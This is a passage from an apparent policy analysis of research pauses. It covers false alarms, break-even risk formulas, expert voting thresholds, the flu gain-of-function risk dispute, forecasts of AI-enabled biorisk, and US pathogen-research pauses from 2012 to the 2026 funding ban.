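People who hesitate to warn often worry that false alarms will lead others to ignore later warnings. The best evidence on this comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent enough to count. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between places, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people than expected. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, people's beliefs about the number of false alarms were unrelated to the actual number in their county, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to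 say they took shelter. The first study deserves more weight because deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but false alarms clearly don't always make people ignore later warnings.

It is also uncertain how well this carries over to science. A family in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year, while a biologist may see two or three calls for a pause in a career. Although the gene-splicing alarm was false, scientists still returned to Asilomar in 2025 to sign a warning about mirror life. The public seems to have remembered the biologists' candour more than their mistake. Researchers who had put their work aside had more reason than the public to resent the false alarm, and a voluntary pause depends on their cooperation.

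## How much expert agreement should be enough

When the possible loss is very large, a pause should not require most specialists to think the research dangerous, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous loss can outweigh the certain losses from stopping for a year. How small a chance is enough to justify a pause depends on how bad the disaster would be, how much would be lost by pausing and how much of the risk the pause would remove.

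### A break-even probability

Let *p* be the chance that continued work causes the disaster, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of the risk that a pause removes, and *C* the cost of pausing. If the work goes on, the average loss to expect is *p* times *L*. A pause saves a share *r* of that and costs *C*, so it is worth having when *prL* is greater than *C*. In other words, pause when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

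Suppose a pause would cost $2 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The break-even probability of disaster is $2 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.04 percent. A scientist who is 99.9 percent sure that the work is harmless should still favour this pause, because the remaining 0.1 percent is above break-even.

The result is sensitive to *r*. If most of the work moves to another country and the pause removes only 5 percent of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 0.4 percent. The formula also treats a $10 trillion loss as exactly a thousand times worse than a $10 billion one, although a society might never recover from the larger loss. Using a larger *L* can account for this.

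### What a warning adds

A warning is useful only if experts give it more often when the danger is real. Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.01 percent before anyone speaks up. Of a million such projects, 100 would be dangerous and 999,900 would be safe. If experts warn about 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the safe ones, they will issue 80 correct warnings and 99,990 false ones. Any given warning then has an 80 in 100,070 chance of being correct, or about 0.08 percent. That is twice the break-even figure, so a pause is worthwhile.

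Now suppose the experts are more easily alarmed and warn about half of the safe projects. They still catch 80 of the dangerous ones, but they also issue 499,950 false warnings. A warning then raises the chance of disaster to only about 0.016 percent, so the work should go on. With these figures, a warning from experts who catch 80 percent of dangerous projects justifies a pause only if they raise false alarms about at most a fifth of safe ones.

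Even the better experts are wrong about 1,250 times for every time they are right. Pausing each time they are wrong would cost $2.5 trillion, but halving the damage from a single $10 trillion disaster would save $5 trillion. A good rule can therefore produce a long run of false alarms. Researchers would find such a rule hard to keep following, though, because they might pause repeatedly throughout their careers without ever seeing the danger they had avoided.

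The weak point is the starting figure, which nobody can look up for a new kind of research. If the initial chance were 0.001 percent, the same warning would raise it to only 0.008 percent, too little to justify stopping.

### How many experts out of twenty

Suppose a field appoints 20 experts who judge independently. Each objects to 5 percent of safe projects and 40 percent of dangerous ones. If one objection is enough to stop a project, a safe project proceeds only if none of the 20 experts objects. The probability of that is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so this rule stops about 64 percent of safe projects. Requiring a majority to object would almost never stop safe projects, but it would also let most dangerous ones proceed.

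| Objections needed, out of 20 | Safe projects stopped | Dangerous projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 58% |
| 11 (a majority) | practically none | 13% |

On average, a safe project draws one objection and a dangerous one draws eight, so a sensible cutoff lies somewhere between. Four objections are 2.6 times as likely for a dangerous project as for a safe one, which raises a 0.01 percent chance of danger to only 0.026 percent, below the break-even figure of 0.04 percent. Five are 33 times as likely and raise it to about 0.33 percent, which is above break-even. In this example, then, objections from five experts, a quarter of the total, should be enough to stop the work.

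Majorities have a good reputation because of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. He showed that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. But if each expert spots a real danger only 40 percent of the time, adding experts makes the majority less likely to spot it. A majority of 100 such experts would spot the danger less than 2 percent of the time.

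The wording of the question matters too. An expert who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of disaster will truthfully answer no to "Is this work likely to cause a disaster?" and yes to "Is the chance above one in 2,500?" A panel that votes on the first question may allow work that every member thinks is too risky.

All these figures assume that the experts judge independently, which they rarely do. They read the same papers, trained in the same laboratories and often trust the same few colleagues. Suppose the 20 belong to four schools of thought, each with five members who always agree. Five objections may then reflect a single judgement, and the five-vote rule stops 19 percent of safe projects instead of 0.3 percent. To avoid this, the field would have to raise the cutoff to ten votes, which would catch only about half of the dangers. The swine flu advisers of 1976 had all learned the same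 theories, so their opinions were closer to a single judgement than to several independent ones. It helps to collect opinions in writing before the experts confer, and to ask each expert what evidence they are relying on.

### When one laboratory can decide for everyone

Without a rule, each laboratory decides for itself, and the work stops only if all of them hold back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this leads to too much risky work even when everyone means well. Each laboratory estimates, with some error, whether an experiment would do more good than harm. The laboratory with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead, even if the others are cautious.

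In their model, each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, typically about one unit. If an experiment would do one unit of net harm, a single laboratory has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If *q* is that chance and *N* is the number of laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, which is about 50 percent for four laboratories and 97 percent for twenty.

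Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported one or two dozen rabbits in 1859 to hunt. Many others could have done the same but had not. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a harder case. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, fear of a German bomb led him to confide in colleagues. Other physicists may have noticed the same thing and kept quiet, but Rotblat's disclosure was enough to set off the British bomb project.

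A veto has the opposite fault. When any one member can block a decision, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic member decides for the rest. If any one of 20 experts can halt a project, 64 percent of safe projects stop. That figure comes from the same formula, with the chance of a false alarm replacing the chance of an overly optimistic estimate.

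Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, or else require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. If estimates of the benefit are typically off by one unit, a laboratory that knows one other could do the experiment should go ahead only if it expects a benefit of at least 0.54 units. With four laboratories in all, the threshold rises to one unit. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, the same philosophers (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) found that a majority vote among five actors did almost as well as a decision-maker who knew the true value.

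Majorities do well in that model because errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and a mistake in either direction does about the same harm. Neither is true of a rare catastrophe that most experts would overlook. The vote is a good way to correct for one laboratory's enthusiasm, but it is unreliable for detecting unlikely disasters.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only people able to do the work can vote, the vote excludes those who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never learned how. This is a serious bias in research, since the specialists in a technique are mostly people who thought it worth learning. Extending the vote to everyone the work might affect would remove the bias, but most of those voters would know little about the technique.

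The three philosophers admit that deferring to the group would seem to require Galileo to stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Daniel Ellsberg to keep the Pentagon Papers secret. One of their replies is that people remember the mavericks who turned out right. Another is that scholars used to be so deferential that a little recklessness did good, whereas modern science rewards originality. Both replies are plausible, but neither is backed by a count of mavericks who were right and wrong. This worry about deference applies more strongly to publishing an idea than to releasing an organism, because other people can reject a bad idea after hearing it.

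### Two estimates for the same experiments

A voting rule helps little when experts disagree about *p* by a factor of millions, as they did over bird flu. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published in December 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of making flu strains that are both deadly and easy to catch. Lipsitch is an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Inglesby had signed the Cambridge Working Group's statement that July.

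They started from accident records for American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels. Workers there had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of about 0.2 percent. In models of flu, one infected worker had a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent for each laboratory-year. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world, and the two authors assumed that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die. They therefore estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

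They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be wrong. Flu laboratories often have better protection than the standard, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which made the accident rate look too low.

Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory did some of these experiments, answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He noted that none of the four infections involved a virus and took one infection per 70,000 person-years as an upper limit. He then reduced that figure for each precaution in his laboratory, where ten people had access, and concluded that an infection that spread to someone else would happen "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step in *Reply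 to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Reason for lowering the risk | Fouchier divides by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary, and people make mistakes |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The drugs may not work on an altered strain |
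| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, if anyone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 | Useless if nobody notices the infection |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread in people |

The two estimates for a single laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier puts the chance of an infection about 2,000 times lower, and the chance that the infection then spreads 20,000 times lower.

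The critics have the stronger argument about method. By a standard statistical rule, seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to three divided by 2,044, or 0.15 percent, so it does not show that the rate is tiny. That upper limit is close to the figure Fouchier rejected. His precautions also tend to fail together. If a worker doesn't notice an exposure, nobody gives drugs or imposes quarantine, so multiplying the two reductions overstates the protection. In the American accidents of 2014, staff sent dangerous material to other laboratories in the belief that it was harmless, and the airtight cabinets at the sending laboratory could not protect the people who received it.

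Fouchier was right, however, that an average for American laboratories is a poor estimate of the risk at his own, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that extra safeguards justify a somewhat lower estimate. The risk in Rotterdam was probably below their range, but nobody has the data to say how far below.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argued that the chance of a flaw in the collider arguments could be much larger than the risk they estimated. The same doubt applies to a figure like one in 33 billion. If Fouchier's critics have just a 1 percent chance of being right, even the bottom of their range implies a risk of at least one in a million per laboratory-year, about 33,000 times his figure.

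Assuming a $10 trillion loss, as before, the expected damage per laboratory-year is $1 billion to $10 billion by the critics' estimates, about $300 by Fouchier's, and $10 million by the compromise. Hardly any laboratory produces a billion dollars' worth of knowledge in a year, but almost any produces $300 worth, so the research is rarely worth the risk by the critics' estimates and almost always worth it by Fouchier's. By the compromise estimate, the answer depends on how valuable the research is.

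Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the experiments' value should be measured by how much more they offer than other uses of the same money, such as vaccine research. The possibility of unforeseen discoveries doesn't favor the experiments, since the alternatives may produce them too. They add that the bird flu experiments had no visible effect on governments' plans for a bird flu pandemic. Lipsitch later argued in Scientific American's *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent* that the creation of such strains should end permanently.

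Fouchier replied that natural flu pandemics arrive about every 30 years, which makes nature far more dangerous than any laboratory. This is true even on his critics' numbers, and it helps his case more than they acknowledge. They put the risk from a year of experiments at between 1/330 and 1/33 of the annual natural risk. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, a year of experiments would offset its own danger by reducing one year's harm from natural pandemics by 0.3 to 3 percent. But nobody has shown that the experiments achieve that reduction.

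The US government later commissioned an independent assessment, which quantified the risks but described the benefits only in words. To address this mismatch, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes that funders add the expected damage to a project's budget and then decide whether the science is worth the full price. The Global Priorities Project, which published an earlier version of the idea, says that price could be set through compulsory liability insurance or through an official estimate and a payment of that amount. A price avoids an all-or-nothing decision and gives laboratories a reason to become safer. But someone still has to choose between estimates of $300 and $10 billion, and no insurer could pay for a global pandemic.

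### Forecasts of epidemics that AI might help cause

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked a panel for probabilities directly. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated how large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put that risk at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

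Most of the panel expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, and later models have gone well beyond it. If the experts had updated as they said they would, their estimate would have risen from 0.3 percent to about 1.5 percent. But Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader definition of disaster. The two panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone went back on what they had said. But it suggests that people are poor at predicting how a future test result will change their beliefs, which makes it harder to design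 a trigger in advance.

The median also obscures wide disagreement. In the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. With a break-even figure of 0.04 percent, a majority of the panel would favour action, but at least a quarter would think the risk far too small to justify it.

Parry and colleagues could check some of the panel's other predictions against a trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2 percent completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecast had been 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40 and 30 percent, and the generalist forecasters'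 were the most accurate. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to include people with good forecasting records on a panel that estimates probabilities.

After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 percent and the range narrowed. Some of that agreement came from new evidence and some may have come from respondents imitating one another, but the survey does not show how much came from each. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what later models can do.

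The first panel's answers about safeguards bear directly on *r*. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.25 percent. With protections against misuse of the models and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders, the figure fell to 0.4 percent, only 0.1 percentage points above the baseline. A pause in AI development might remove the remainder, but its advocates could not credit it with removing the whole 1.25 percent if cheaper measures would remove most of that risk.

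### When nobody can estimate the chance

For mirror bacteria, there are no accident records and no similar organisms to learn from. In such cases, many people turn to the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a threat is no excuse for ignoring it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat. A 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in the United States, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

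Neither version specifies when to stop an experiment. One rule that does is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one plan is worth 7 with good luck and 6 with bad, and another is worth 15 with good luck and 5 with bad. Someone following maximin would pick the first plan even if bad luck were very unlikely.

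The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, to cases that meet four conditions. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, the worst outcome of the risky option is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting all four, if the scientists who raised the alarm are right that chemists can get most of the benefits without a living cell. Gene splicing in 1974 failed the second condition, since biologists expected to gain a great deal from it. Frontier AI also fails that condition for anyone who expects it to cure diseases or end poverty.

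The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. Stopping flu research might leave the world unprepared for a natural pandemic, so the principle would rule out both the research and the pause. Defenders answer that the principle applies only to severe and credible threats, and that the dangers of acting and of holding back are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also give grounds for rejecting it. This consistency test is useful because supporters of a pause must then look for disasters that the pause itself could cause.

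A related objection applies to the break-even formula. As *L* grows, the probability needed for a pause shrinks towards zero. If someone claims that an experiment could end civilisation and values that loss at $10,000 trillion, the example's threshold falls from one in 2,500 to one in 2.5 million. Anyone could apparently stop any experiment by claiming a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who gets a wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

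*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) defends the low threshold, using the space shuttle *Challenger* as its main example. The night before the shuttle's launch in January 1986, engineers argued for hours that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Officials at NASA, the US space agency, said they were appalled by the advice, and the engineers' own managers overruled it. The launch went ahead, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was about one in 100. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk need much stronger evidence than people who want others to take it seriously.

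He answers the mugging objection by saying that society has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a fair reply about AI, where the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 percent. It doesn't help with a threat whose probability is minute, or one where nobody agrees who the experts are.

If people would tell the same frightening story about both safe and dangerous experiments, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of *p*, however large the loss in the story. A specialist who can explain how the harm would happen, and say which observation would disprove it, should change that estimate, because such a case is harder to make about safe work. But if *L* is large enough, the estimate people held before any warning may already exceed the threshold for stopping. They then have to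 ask whether stopping could cause an equally large loss, since imagining a catastrophe from continuing the research doesn't make it more credible than one imagined from stopping.

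## Which experiments stop: the pauses on pathogen research since 2012

Even when experts agree on how much risk is too much, they still have to decide which experiments carry it. In 1974 Paul Berg and the other signatories did this by describing two types of DNA molecule. This is harder for pathogens. Viruses and bacteria mutate as they multiply, so a laboratory can end up with a more dangerous strain without trying to make one. Much ordinary work on vaccines and drug resistance also involves strains that differ from wild ones in ways that sound alarming. Whoever writes the definition has to predict experimental results that scientists don't yet know.

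Since 2012 there have been three pauses on research of this kind, each with its own definition.

### The flu researchers' own pause

By late 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had finished experiments with the H5N1 bird flu virus in ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, and both had papers awaiting publication in journals. In December a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. The board had never made such a recommendation before.

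On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. Berg had asked colleagues to stop because nobody could rule out harm, but the flu researchers thought their work was safe and valuable, and stopped because other people were alarmed. They wanted time to explain the benefits and precautions, and for governments to discuss the work.

The pause covered any work leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and any work with the strains the researchers had already made. They would continue testing how well natural strains spread. Few laboratories did such work, and anyone in the field could tell whether the pause covered a planned experiment.

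The pause lasted well beyond the planned sixty days. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended extending it. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, and by the end of June the journals had published both. The researchers still did not resume their experiments, because governments had not yet decided on the conditions for doing so. On 23 January 2013, after just over a year, 40 of them declared the pause over in countries that had made that decision. They told colleagues who worked in the United States or with US funding to keep waiting. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that less than a month later, on 21 February, the US government released two policy documents, one of which set out the criteria for funding such experiments on H5N1.

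In the spring of 2013 a different bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China. That August Fouchier, Kawaoka and 20 colleagues announced that they planned similar experiments on it, and the US health department had to extend its review, which had covered only H5N1, to the new virus.

In March 2012, while the pause was on, the government told its funding agencies to look for projects that combined any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins with any of seven worrying outcomes, such as drug resistance or easier spread. A match led to a review and a plan for managing the risk, and the work could usually continue. The 15 included anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, but not the SARS virus, which had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, or the related MERS virus, which scientists didn't identify until later in 2012.

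### The funding pause of 2014

The government imposed the second pause. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), dated 17 October, cited that summer's accidents at federal laboratories, which had also prompted the opposing statements by two groups of scientists. None of the accidents involved a virus deliberately made more dangerous, but they showed that careful laboratories make mistakes. The government therefore stopped the experiments whose products would do the most harm in a similar accident.

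This time the pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. Studies of natural strains could continue unless they were reasonably anticipated to have the same result. The government withheld new funding for the covered research and asked everyone else doing it, including those with private funding, to stop voluntarily. The US health department's page *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research* describes the pause as lasting while the government assessed the risks and benefits.

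Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later told The New York Times that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The Blaze (2017) reports that five of the exceptions were for work on flu and five for work on MERS. An agency head could grant an exception for work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. To test treatments, some MERS researchers needed laboratory animals that could catch the disease. The pause covered that work because the animals were mammals, although the researchers argued that it made the virus no more dangerous to people.

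Officials who reviewed the projects one by one let nearly half of them continue, so the wording of the definition only partly determined which ones stopped. The definition may have been too broad, or the officials too lenient, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

The pause may also have missed work that it should have covered. In the disputed case, EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, used part of an NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In the Reason magazine article *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) counts this as gain-of-function research that NIH kept funding throughout the pause. NIH staff had reviewed the grant in 2016 and concluded that the pause did not apply because they did not expect these viruses to become more dangerous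 to people. They required the researchers to stop and report it if an altered virus grew much faster than the original.

In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly, which EcoHealth denied. It also said the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

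People still argue over whether to call that work gain-of-function, but the word "anticipated" is more instructive. The less scientists know about a virus, the less they can reasonably anticipate about it, so a test based on what they anticipate is easiest to pass for the viruses they understand least.

### Reviews in place of a pause

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the second pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months. The health department replaced it with a framework for reviewing projects one at a time, which did not list specific viruses. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), the framework covered any enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and a panel of experts had to assess the safety, benefits, risks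 and ethics of each proposal before the department considered funding it.

In theory, this definition was better because it would have covered H7N9 without an amendment and left out strains that were dangerous only to mice. Klotz and Koblentz, two specialists in biological weapons policy, thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that experts still wanted to know how scientists should publish the results responsibly.

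The review process was weakest at referral, because NIH decided which projects the panel would see and also funded them. Britschgi reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments over the years, let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, and never saw the Wuhan work. In 2018 it approved flu projects by Fouchier and Kawaoka, but the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it the following February. Since NIH was choosing among projects it had funded, outsiders could not tell whether it referred so few because few were dangerous.

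In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, tried to simplify these rules by merging the reviews of listed agents with the newer reviews of potential pandemic pathogens. It also extended both to cover more research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, who had helped produce the high estimates of risk from flu research, gave the new policy an A minus. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the projects. Funding agencies would still decide which projects needed the toughest review.

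According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May, so nobody found out how well the original worked.

### The suspensions of 2025

The third pause came after a change in government and was not prompted by a new warning from experts. Some scientists, including Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had been asking for a stop for years. The new health secretary and the new NIH director both believed that research of this kind had created the virus behind COVID-19, a claim that remains disputed.

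The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), told agencies to suspend federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home until a new policy was ready, and to end it in China and in other countries without adequate oversight. The science office had 120 days to write the policy. The definition applied to any infectious agent or toxin and to research that sought or achieved at least one of seven outcomes:

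- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to drugs or other protection, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a human population more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an agent that has died out or been eradicated.

These are nearly the same seven outcomes as in the March 2012 policy, but in 2025 they led to a suspension rather than a review, and applied to every disease-causing microbe rather than 15 agents. Two qualifications were meant to limit the definition. The research had to involve making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, and be capable of causing "significant societal consequences", which the order did not define.

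NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, suspended all support for projects that met the definition, allowed no exceptions, and gave researchers until 30 June to check their own work for anything the agency had missed.

In July NIH suspended about 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them, more than the first press reports had. Twelve of the 22 were listed because of the outcome about resistance. Most of the tuberculosis projects used common techniques to find genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or escape the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) complained in a letter for 40 organisations that the stop-work orders covered experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more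 than 40 years. Both organisations speak for people who do this research or want it done, but nobody has put forward a plausible way for these projects to start a pandemic.

The list was this long partly because NIH's leaders had told staff to stop removing projects on their own judgement. Staff at its infectious-disease institute had listed projects that might fall under the definition, then removed those they thought did not. NIH said in a statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that they had done this "inappropriately". Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause and leave the final decisions to the coming policy. Treatment Action Group reports that Memoli also flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension.

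There is a case for Memoli's decision to stop all doubtful research and review it afterwards, which is a sensible way to deal with a serious danger if the review takes weeks. The order allowed four months for a new policy, and a tuberculosis laboratory might survive a pause of that length. But the government missed its deadline of 2 September 2025 and took almost eleven more months to publish the policy.

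A broad definition also does nothing about projects that nobody reports. Ebright told Britschgi that the list included almost no virus research, although dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. He accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by leaving them out. Ebright has campaigned against this research for years, and no independent review has tested his accusation. Still, the list of gain-of-function projects has more on tuberculosis than on all viruses combined, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of another pandemic that prompted the order. Supporters and opponents of a pause agreed that NIH had stopped the wrong experiments.

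### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July. It turns the pause into a permanent ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also bans federal funding for any life sciences research that involves "countries of concern".

The officials who wrote it kept the seven outcomes and describe their approach as based on risk instead of lists. The table shows how much the definition has changed.

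| Rule | Organisms | What brings a project under it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012 | H5N1 bird flu | It would help the virus spread among mammals | The researchers stop |
| US review policy, 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Any of seven outcomes | Review |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses | A reasonable expectation of more harm to mammals or more spread among them | No new federal money |
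| Framework, 2017 | Any enhanced pathogen | It is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Review by a panel |
| Policy of 2024, never in force | Listed agents, and any potential pandemic pathogen | Listed outcomes, or an enhanced pandemic threat | Review |
| Order, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | It seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, with possible significant consequences | Suspension |
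| Policy of 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | As in 2025, or a substantial risk of such an outcome | Ban on federal money |

The ban has changed since the 2025 order. It now covers projects with "a substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, even if nobody is seeking that outcome. The outcome about susceptibility now includes animals and plants as well as people. The government also dropped the requirement that the research make an agent more harmful or more transmissible, so a project that produces only drug resistance is now clearly covered if the consequences could be serious enough.

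Under the policy, serious consequences are substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system. They can include an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is itself dangerous. A strict reviewer could therefore count an experiment as dangerous because of what people could learn from its published results, even if the organism never left the laboratory.

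A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of mirror organisms. Nineteen months after 38 scientists published their warning, the US government had agreed never to fund what they warned about. This blocked little research, because nobody is close to making a mirror bacterium and the footnote does not mention the work on mirror molecules that the same scientists wanted to protect. The footnote is oddly placed, because the first outcome is about making an existing agent more harmful and a mirror bacterium would be a new one. The policy also covers only agents "capable of causing" disease or other harm. Sceptics dispute that mirror life could cause such harm, but the footnote includes mirror organisms outright, so that dispute does not affect funding.

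The ban does not cover a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes. The government can fund this work after a review. The scientist and a university committee first write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. Then a single independent review body for the whole government advises the funding agency, ideally within 90 days. An expedited review, for emergencies and matters critical to national security, should take no more than 30 days.

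The review body has a narrower job than the 2017 panel, which could approve an experiment that made a pathogen more dangerous if the benefits justified it. The new body must ensure that a project does not meet the definition of dangerous research, and the scientist's plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it outside that definition. The rule is less clear because one footnote includes an instruction to weigh a contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm. Some reviewers may read this as an exception to the ban for medically valuable work, but others may not.

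The review body is also less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and the agencies do not have to follow its recommendations. Britschgi notes that oversight from outside the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress. A Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a separate board to provide it. The existing review body does fix one fault of the 2017 system, in which the panel saw only what the agencies sent. Each year, it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work was not covered.

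### Expert judgement inside the rule

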